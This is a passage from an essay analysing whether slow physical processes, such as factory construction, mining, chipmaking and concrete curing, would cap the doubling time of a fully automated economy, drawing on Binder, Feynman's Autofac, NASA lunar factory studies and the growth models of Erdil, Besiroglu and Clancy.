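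Binder thinks that mining and smelting could probably keep up. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and need more advanced manufacturing. He says they could plausibly constrain growth more than energy does, and that they are harder to analyse from first principles. Chips look like the hardest of the three. Making one might take eight weeks even with most of the queueing removed, and an economy that doubled every 16 days would grow elevenfold in that time.

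Nobody has built the solar power system either. Manufacturers don't yet sell large numbers of panels with two perovskite layers, and the panels would have to survive a year of rain with only very thin moisture barriers to protect them. One catalyst in the batteries has worked for hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last nearly 9,000. If it failed, using a simpler catalyst would lower the batteries' efficiency only from about 55% to 50%. If the panels failed after three months, the damage would also be smaller than it sounds, because the economy would have doubled more than five times by then.

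Such growth also couldn't last long on Earth. Binder's table of materials runs from today's 18 terawatts of power to 6,000 terawatts, which would require covering all the land in solar panels. That increase is 8.4 doublings, which would take about four and a half months at 16 days per doubling.

### Smaller machines

Another way to speed up the cycle is to make the machinery smaller. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Feynman 2024), the engineer Carl Feynman describes what he calls an Autofac, a metal box about a metre across that contains a small robot, a lathe, a milling machine and about ten other tools. Given steel castings, electronics and a few other supplies, it would build a copy of itself in about five weeks.

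Feynman estimates that one machinist in an ordinary machine shop would need about a year to build another complete shop. He gets this figure by subtracting the cost of the steel from the price of the machines and treating the rest as wages. A professional machinist he asked thought it was about right. A robot that never rests would take a quarter of the time, and Feynman doubles the result because robots are clumsy. That gives about six months for a full-size shop, which happens to fall within Binder's range of four to eight months for an economy with production methods suited to cheap robots.

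The reduction from six months to five weeks comes entirely from building everything at one-fifth scale. A part that is a fifth as long, wide and deep contains 1/125 as much metal. If the cutting tool moves at its usual speed but makes a cut a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, it removes 1/25 as much metal per second, so it finishes the part in a fifth of the time. After a year, one Autofac would have become about 1,000, weighing 50 tonnes in all, while one full-size shop, which started out 125 times as heavy, would have become four, weighing 25 tonnes. Once there were enough small machines, they could build larger ones.

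Some equipment doesn't shrink well. Small electric motors are bulky for the power they deliver, and small ovens lose heat quickly because they have more surface area relative to their volume. Heat loss also sets a minimum size for a steel mill. Feynman guesses that a batch of molten steel should be at least a cubic metre, so one mill would serve about 15,000 Autofacs. He stopped at one-fifth scale because anything smaller would require watchmakers' techniques.

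Making things smaller speeds up some of the slow processes from earlier sections but not others. A casting a fifth as thick cools 25 times as fast, according to the diffusion formula. But cement hardens no faster in a small mould than in a large one, and a smaller chip still needs all its layers.

The main objection to the five-week figure also concerns chips, which the Autofac doesn't make. It receives them in a "starter pack" of about a kilogram, along with wire, insulation and everything else that isn't steel. Commenters on Feynman's post pointed out that these parts account for a large share of the work despite weighing little. One of them, who had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining, listed what an independent system would have to produce, including circuit boards, chips, plastics, lubricants and furnace linings.

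The five weeks therefore cover only the metalworking stage of the replication loop. If chips took eight weeks to make, suppliers would have to start about three times as many as the Autofacs needed at the time, which is possible but expensive. The supplies also have to grow as fast as the machines. Feynman's plan for a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic would need a billion starter packs within two years, or about a million tonnes of the hardest parts to make.

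Another reader argued that the Autofac would be less efficient than ordinary industry because it does without specialised alloys and hard carbide cutting tools. Feynman replied that speed matters far more, and his comparison with the full-size shop supports him as long as the efficiency losses are moderate. But shrinking gains only a factor of five in speed, which would be cancelled out if the simpler tools took five times as long to do the same work.

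### A factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team studying uses of automation in space considered a system that would need far fewer supplies from outside. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the team's results in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. One chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), proposes a remotely controlled lunar factory that could build copies of itself, which could then do the same.

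In the version that Freitas (1981) describes, a rocket would deliver a "seed" of 100 tons of equipment, which would grow into a full factory using lunar soil. The designers sized the equipment to process enough material for another seed in about a year. That is close to Binder's estimate for an economy with present technology, but it supports the estimate only weakly, because the year was a design target and the team never tested whether the machines could meet it. The Moon is also a harder place to work than Earth, because it has very little carbon or hydrogen. Over most of its surface, a solar-powered factory would be in darkness for two weeks at a time, so an economy that depended on sunlight there could hardly double in two weeks.

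The NASA team spent much of its effort on closure. A factory has full closure if it can make all its own parts and all the tools needed to make them. The team allowed for importing parts from Earth that were light but hard to make, such as microelectronics. A later paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible*, treats near-complete closure of matter, energy and information as the most critical issue for any self-replicating machine.

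Closure affects such a machine's doubling time as well as its feasibility. The parts that designers prefer to import tend to have the longest supply chains, so estimates that exclude them omit some of the longest waits. A system with full closure would probably replicate more slowly than the same system with imported chips.

### Insects and microbes

Living things make all their own parts, so in one sense they have full closure, and many multiply quickly. The fastest algae double every couple of hours. At 29 °C a fruit fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. If half of these are female and all survive, the Euler-Lotka equation gives a doubling time of 1.1 days. Forethought chose flies and the slower-breeding rats as models for the fastest possible machinery because both have brains and can respond to their surroundings. Bacteria multiply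 faster but seem too simple to build an industrial economy.

These examples show that complicated objects can copy themselves within days. They don't set a limit for machines, because evolution doesn't select for fast growth alone. But they may make fast replication look easier than it is, because animals find their materials ready-made. A fly larva eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have produced, and it only has to take them apart and rearrange them. The equivalent for a factory would be a supply of ready-made alloys and circuit boards. If the fly's food comes from maize, the full cycle also includes the four months that maize takes to grow.

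That objection explains only part of the difference. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, makes its own food from sunlight, air and dissolved minerals, and still doubles in one to five days. Algae can double faster and could feed the flies. But industry has to extract much of its material from rock. Miners process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and making a kilogram of aluminium takes about 76 MJ. As Binder notes, algae also can't generate electricity, send energy over long distances or hold a large rigid shape.

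The biological figures also hold only while there is plenty of room. If a bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram multiplied, with its population doubling every two hours, the population would outweigh the Earth in eleven days. Real populations slow down long before that because they run out of food, or because the cells pile up, block each other's light and trap heat. Duckweed stops growing once it covers the pond. Solar-powered machines would face the same limit because they also have to spread out to collect sunlight, and making each machine smaller wouldn't give them more light.

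### Machines built from molecules

Some researchers think that advanced nanotechnology could combine the speed of microbes with the abilities of machines. Its devices would assemble products molecule by molecule, under precise control. Forethought treats it as a possible last stage of industrial growth, after robot factories, arguing that smaller things are faster to build. If such devices worked, they could replace many furnaces, castings and concrete foundations, and so remove the waiting time these require.

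Nobody has built a general-purpose device of this kind, and small size has drawbacks. A machine that copies itself has to carry a whole factory, most of which is idle while the machine does other work. An excavator digs better partly because it doesn't also have to refine its own fuel. Proteins, the best molecular machines today, break down at temperatures far below those of a steel furnace.

Binder leaves nanotechnology out of his calculations as too speculative, but he discusses its possible effects. Wires made by molecular machines would still have to carry current across the country, and batteries made by them would still depend on the strength of chemical bonds. A nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and moved it over long distances would therefore take weeks to double. One that used all its power where it was generated could avoid the need for long-distance transmission.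 The thickness of its solar panels would then set the limit, and Binder can't rule out that its energy supply could double in several days.

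## Why a convincing example has been hard to find

Anyone who thinks a slow process would stop an automated economy from doubling in a given time has to defend four premises about it:

1. The replication loop needs the product.
2. Making it takes long compared with the doubling time, however many copies run side by side.
3. Nothing faster can do the same job.
4. It makes up a large share of what the loop builds, or nobody can start enough of it early.

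All four conditions have to hold for the same process and at the same speed of growth. Even then the economy would only slow down, because no delay sets an absolute ceiling on growth.

Most proposed examples satisfy two or three of the premises. Whisky and antibody drugs fail the first, because no factory needs them. Transformers mostly fail the second, because most of the wait is time spent in a queue. Rubber trees and coke ovens are slow and some industries need them, but they fail the third, because chemical plants make rubber and steelmakers can do without coke. Silicon ingots, lithography mirrors and (at moderate speeds) chips fail the fourth. Durability tests also fail the first, because an economy needs them to improve its machines but not to copy the ones it has.

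Factories come closest to satisfying all four premises. The loop needs them, they make up about half of capital, and they take months or years to build. People who reject this example dispute the second premise, arguing that robots would build factories much faster. Their objection depends on a forecast, unlike the objection to whisky, which is already known to be true.

### Comparing the candidates

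The table treats a process as starting to matter when waiting for it would add a tenth to the cost of expanding all capital. If s is the item's share of capital, this happens when

s × (growth of the economy during the wait − 1) = 0.1

An item that makes up a tenth of capital therefore reaches the threshold when the economy doubles once during the wait. For factories and mines, the calculation assumes that builders spread their spending evenly. The last column shows results for today's time and for the fastest time, where there is one.

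The shares and everything in the last column are judgements. Binder's figures support the shares for factories and chips. Most of the other shares are guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

| Process | Time now | Fastest known | Share of capital | Possible substitute | Starts to matter at a doubling time of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a factory | 1–2 years | 6 months | 50% | Converting an old plant | 2–4 years; 1 year |
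| Commissioning a heavy plant | About 9 months | 3 months (assumed) | 10% | Exact copies of a working plant | 9 months; 3 months |
| Building a mine | 2.6 years | No good figure | 2% | Bigger open pits, recycling | 7 months |
| Growing rubber | 6 years | 1 year (dandelions) | 0.1% | Synthetic rubber | 11 months; 8 weeks |
| Making a chip | Up to 26 weeks | 8 weeks (estimated) | 0.7% | Older chips | 7 weeks; 2 weeks |
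| Making an EUV machine | About a year | No good figure | 0.05% | Older lithography | 7 weeks |
| Making a large transformer | 3 months | 1 month (assumed) | 1% | Several smaller units | 4 weeks; 9 days |
| Hardening concrete | 28 days | 3 hours | 5% | Steel frames and piles | 18 days; 2 hours |
| Heating a furnace lining | 2 weeks | 3.5 days | 10% | Ceramic fibre, in some furnaces | 2 weeks; 4 days |
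| Refining copper | 7 days | 1 day | 2% | Aluminium wiring | 3 days; 9 hours |
| Testing a new design | Weeks to years | Days | Almost none | Copying the old design | Doesn't slow copying |

In an economy that doubles every year, only factory construction reaches the line. If the economy doubles every three months, mines and heavy-plant commissioning reach it too, and rubber would as well if nobody could make it synthetically. If it doubles every three weeks, chips, EUV machines and transformers would also reach the line, unless producers cut today's times or found substitutes. If AI needed ten times as much computing as Binder assumes, chips would reach the line at a doubling time of about 20 weeks, assuming they took as long to make as they do today.

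One critic of the fast growth estimates pointed out that a new mine typically takes more than a decade of exploration and study, almost two years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years to build and start up. A defender replied that a three-year wait doesn't limit the economy to doubling every three years, because builders could start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before, and mines are a small part of all capital.

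The defender is right for an economy that doubles every year. But if the economy doubled every three months, mines that took 2.6 years to build would raise the cost of expanding capital more than fourfold, even if they made up 2% of the total. The loop would need much faster mine construction or another source of metal.

Much of the 2.6 years is ordinary construction, but part of it may be work that has to be done in sequence. A deep shaft has room for only a few machines at a time. At three metres a day, a 1,000-metre shaft takes 11 months to sink, and a second crew can't start halfway down. Open pits are again a substitute. They supply most of the world's iron ore, bauxite and copper, and they can be dug faster with more machines.

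### Where the usual replies fail

People answer almost every proposed example with some mix of the same five replies: run more copies of the process, start batches earlier, build a stockpile, use something else, or redesign the process.

Running more copies of a process in parallel raises throughput, so a process that takes a long time need not have a low rate of production. The first unit still takes just as long, though, and throughput rises quickly only if the extra furnaces or polishing machines can be built quickly.

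Starting early works when planners know what they will need, but they must produce extra to cover the economy's growth during the wait. For a six-month process, the extra production is tolerable if the economy doubles every year but not if it doubles every three weeks. Starting early does not help when the next item depends on how the last one performed.

Stockpiles run down faster than people expect. Suppose a warehouse holds a year's supply at today's rate of use, and use doubles every three months. The store lasts for a time t that satisfies

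(2^(t/3) − 1) × 3 / 0.693 = 12

with everything in months. The answer is 5.7 months. A second year's supply would add only another 2.4 months. If use doubled every year, the original store would last nine months, and if it doubled every three weeks, eleven weeks.

The same thing happens to ore in the ground, which is a kind of stockpile. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts the world's iron ore reserves at 190 billion tonnes and yearly extraction at 2.5 billion, enough for 76 years at that rate. If extraction doubled every year, the reserves would last less than six years, and if it doubled every three months, less than two. Other deposits exist, but someone would have to confirm they are worth mining and open mines there within that time.

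A stockpile can still keep production going until something better arrives. Synthetic rubber plants took seven months to build in wartime. An economy doubling every three months would need about 17 months' supply at the initial rate of use to last that long, which is large but not absurd for a cheap material that doesn't spoil.

Substitutes fail when one material does several jobs, as natural rubber does in a heavy tyre, or when the substitute needs the same slow step as the original. For example, a chip with an older design can be made without waiting for an EUV machine, but it still takes months to make in a fab.

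Redesign is the most powerful reply and the hardest to check. It can remove a slow step, as electric furnaces remove the need for coke ovens. But someone has to find and test the new design, and if Trammell is right about parallel research, adding AI engineers will not always make that quicker.

Most of these replies also assume that new plants can be built quickly. Growing more crystals requires more furnaces, making synthetic rubber requires a chemical works, and making older chips requires older lithography machines and fabs to house them. If new plants could not be built and commissioned in less than a year, several other candidates that now look harmless would be harder to dismiss. Factories and heavy-plant commissioning are therefore more important than they appear from their own rows in the table.

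### How slow would investment have to be?

Economists have asked a similar question about a lower growth rate. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered whether delays in building up capital could keep an automated economy from growing explosively. They defined explosive growth as 30% a year for the world economy, or doubling in a little over two and a half years.

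In their model, spending turns into working capital gradually. Some of each dollar becomes useful almost at once and some takes years, with an average delay τ. If the economy would grow at a rate a without the delay, it grows instead at the rate g that satisfies

a = g × (1 + gτ)

They conclude that delays block explosive growth only if investment adjusts much more slowly than the economy would otherwise grow. Given their figures for the productivity of capital, the average delay must be much longer than 18 months to have a substantial effect. They think real delays are probably a few years. A delay of 1/a reduces growth to 62% of what it would have been, a loss they consider small compared with the other uncertainties.

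A cut to 62% matters near a threshold, though. An economy that would otherwise grow at 30% would grow at about 19%, and would no longer count as explosive. With an average delay of two years, it would need an underlying growth rate of 49% to reach 30%. The conclusion probably holds, but only because Binder's estimates are well above 49%.

The model also assumes a spread of delays, which slows growth less than a fixed delay of the same average length. The difference hardly matters at 30% growth but becomes enormous at higher speeds. With an average delay of a year, an economy that is to double every year needs machines 1.7 times as productive as it would need without the delay. If every project took exactly a year, the machines would have to be twice as productive. To double every three weeks, the model requires machines 13 times as productive, while a fixed one-year delay requires them to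 be about 165,000 times as productive. The result is therefore not good evidence about doubling in weeks, and Erdil and Besiroglu don't present it as such.

They judge it "unlikely", which on the paper's scale means a probability of 10% to 33%, that scarce inputs or slow investment would block explosive growth. This judgment covers land and energy as well as capital.

### What China's growth can tell anyone

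Erdil and Besiroglu base part of their case on China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest. They argue that explosive growth would only require doubling that peak rate, with AI to help.

Sceptics take the same record of Chinese growth as a sign of how fast an economy can grow when everything is in its favour. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that China grew from a much lower base. It offers the analogy that a person can survive a car accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600 in the same time.

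Starting from a lower base helped China because it could adopt machines and methods that other countries had already developed. But an automated economy that doubles by copying its own factories isn't inventing anything either. A better reason to doubt the precedent is that China imported many of its machine tools and chips from Germany, Japan and Taiwan. It didn't have to make all the equipment its new factories needed, whereas the world as a whole would.

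The usual reply to the sceptics is that shortages of workers and savings, not physics, held these economies back. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the Erdil and Besiroglu paper, describes labour as probably the only key input that can't readily expand along with the economy. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an essay by an engineer who works on AI systems, gives two more growth records. South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13.2% a year at its peak, and China's electricity production grew by about 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007. The essay argues that complex equipment is expensive largely because of the skilled labour in its supply chain. An MRI scanner, for example, costs over a million dollars mainly because specialists make a few complicated parts in small numbers. If skilled labour were free, much of that cost would disappear.

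Growth also depends on how much people save. As a rough example, suppose an economy's capital is worth 2.5 years of output, 5% of it wears out each year, and people invest 40% of output, roughly what China did in the 2000s. Capital then grows at 0.4/2.5 − 0.05 = 11% a year. If the same economy invested everything, and had enough workers or robots to run the new plants, capital would grow at 35% a year and double in about two years, even if machines worked no faster and took just as long to build.

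China's record therefore provides very little evidence for or against serial time limiting growth. At 10% growth, a factory that takes a year to build costs about a tenth more than one that appears overnight. Nobody would have noticed such a small limit or had much reason to remove it.

### Many small delays

The economist Matt Clancy has made the most serious general case that slow processes will matter, and his argument doesn't depend on one decisive example. In *The Great Inflection* (2023), he and Besiroglu debated whether AI that can do most or all human tasks would bring economic growth of at least 20% a year for a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10% to 20%.

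Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow, diseases take time to progress, and engineers have to build and launch a rocket to learn what is wrong with it. He expects other bottlenecks to come from rare materials, missing data sets or licensing rules. He thinks that together they would prevent explosive growth, though none would do so alone. He also suspects that there are many more he can't name, because the details that matter are hard to see from outside an industry.

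Besiroglu answers that a resource can hold growth back only if it is vital, even advanced technology can't replace it, and great effort can't raise its supply, say, tenfold. These conditions resemble the four premises, except that the last one concerns throughput instead of serial time. Growers could increase the supply of natural rubber tenfold, but it would take six years. The last condition should therefore be that great effort can't raise the supply enough in time.

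To get around slow experiments, he proposes launching tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once instead of one a year. That would waste rockets, but the waste would be acceptable if experiments were holding back the economy. He also expects better-designed experiments and more accurate simulations. Clancy calls much of this speculative, which is fair, but the bottlenecks Clancy leaves unnamed are speculative too.

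Some items on Clancy's list would no longer apply under full automation. Laws and a taste for human performers may slow growth, but they don't lengthen physical processes such as steelmaking. His point about accumulation still applies, and the table allows a rough test of it. If the economy doubles every three months and every process runs at the fastest time listed, building factories adds about 58% to the cost of expanding capital, and commissioning heavy plants adds 10%. Chips, EUV machines, transformers, concrete, furnace linings and copper together add about 2%. It would take a great many more small items like these to add as much as the factories do.

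That sum assumes the waits happen side by side, but delays in a chain raise costs more. Suppose a product passes through twenty stages of two weeks each, from ore to finished machine. Each stage alone would raise costs by 3% in an economy that doubles every year and 11% in one that doubles every three months, so none would stand out. If each stage adds the same value, the whole 40-week chain raises the effective cost by 32% in the first economy and multiplies it by about 3.5 in the second.

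Binder's later calculations include delays along the supply chain, which largely answers this objection. But he can include only the delays he knows about, and he assumes that materials rarely wait between plants. For the twenty-stage product, a one-week wait at each transfer would bring the total to more than a year.

### What the search may have missed

Industry tables can hide a narrow bottleneck inside a broad category. Binder's main table has 398 industries, but its figures for capital use come from only about 70 groups, so every industry in a group gets the same value. Coarse data don't always make estimated growth faster. When Binder ran a simpler model of the United States with 45 industries, growth was about 11% slower than with 398. But a group's average delay doesn't show how long its slowest item takes.

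Suppose a category of goods has an average delay of one month, but 2% of the goods by value take two years and the rest take about two weeks. In an economy that doubles every year, a model that used the average would understate the category's cost by only 3%. If the economy doubled every three months, the true cost would be about five times the model's figure. A search that relies on averages can therefore give the right answer for yearly doubling but miss a decisive delay when growth is faster.

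Robots already have a narrow bottleneck of this sort. Their joints need precision reducers, compact gear units that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, and a humanoid robot contains 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's present output of two types of reducer would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every unit were used for them. Someone looking at gears as a single category would miss this bottleneck. But the shortage is one of throughput. Making reducers requires accuracy to micrometres rather than nanometres, and no clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times within about three years.

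Record times may also be a poor guide to the speeds a whole economy can sustain. If a plant needs 100 separate deliveries, and each arrives in record time 95% of the time, they will all do so only about once in 170 attempts. At 99% reliability, the chance is still only 37%. Builders can hold spares of standard parts, but holding spares, like holding anything idle, costs more in a fast-growing economy.

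Most of the people who have looked for slow steps are economists, AI researchers and physicists, and few have run a smelter or a foundry. This is the hardest weakness in the search to correct. Erdil and Besiroglu try to allow for obstacles that nobody has thought of. They reason that growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 since the age of farming and met one new limit in that time, slow population growth. If new limits appear at that rate, they calculate a 40% chance of meeting another before growth speeds up tenfold. They lower this estimate after looking at particular limits and finding none convincing. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, but it is a reasonable argument against treating an unsuccessful search as proof that no limit exists. Epoch AI also acknowledges that something it didn't consider might hold growth back, and lists physical bottlenecks among the questions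 that need more work.

When the economy grows 3% a year, people have little reason to look for processes that can't be sped up. Waiting costs firms so little that they leave slow steps alone if changing them is any trouble. As a result, some of today's waits are long only because no one has bothered to shorten them, and some that are hard to shorten have probably never been noticed outside their trade.

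Makers of machine tools once faced a wait of this kind. Iron castings cool unevenly, which leaves stresses that slowly bend them out of shape, so manufacturers used to leave the heavy beds of lathes outdoors for months, sometimes for more than a year, before making the final cuts. Few outsiders would have thought to list this wait, although every factory depended on machine tools. Manufacturers now usually relieve the stresses in a furnace, which takes about a day.
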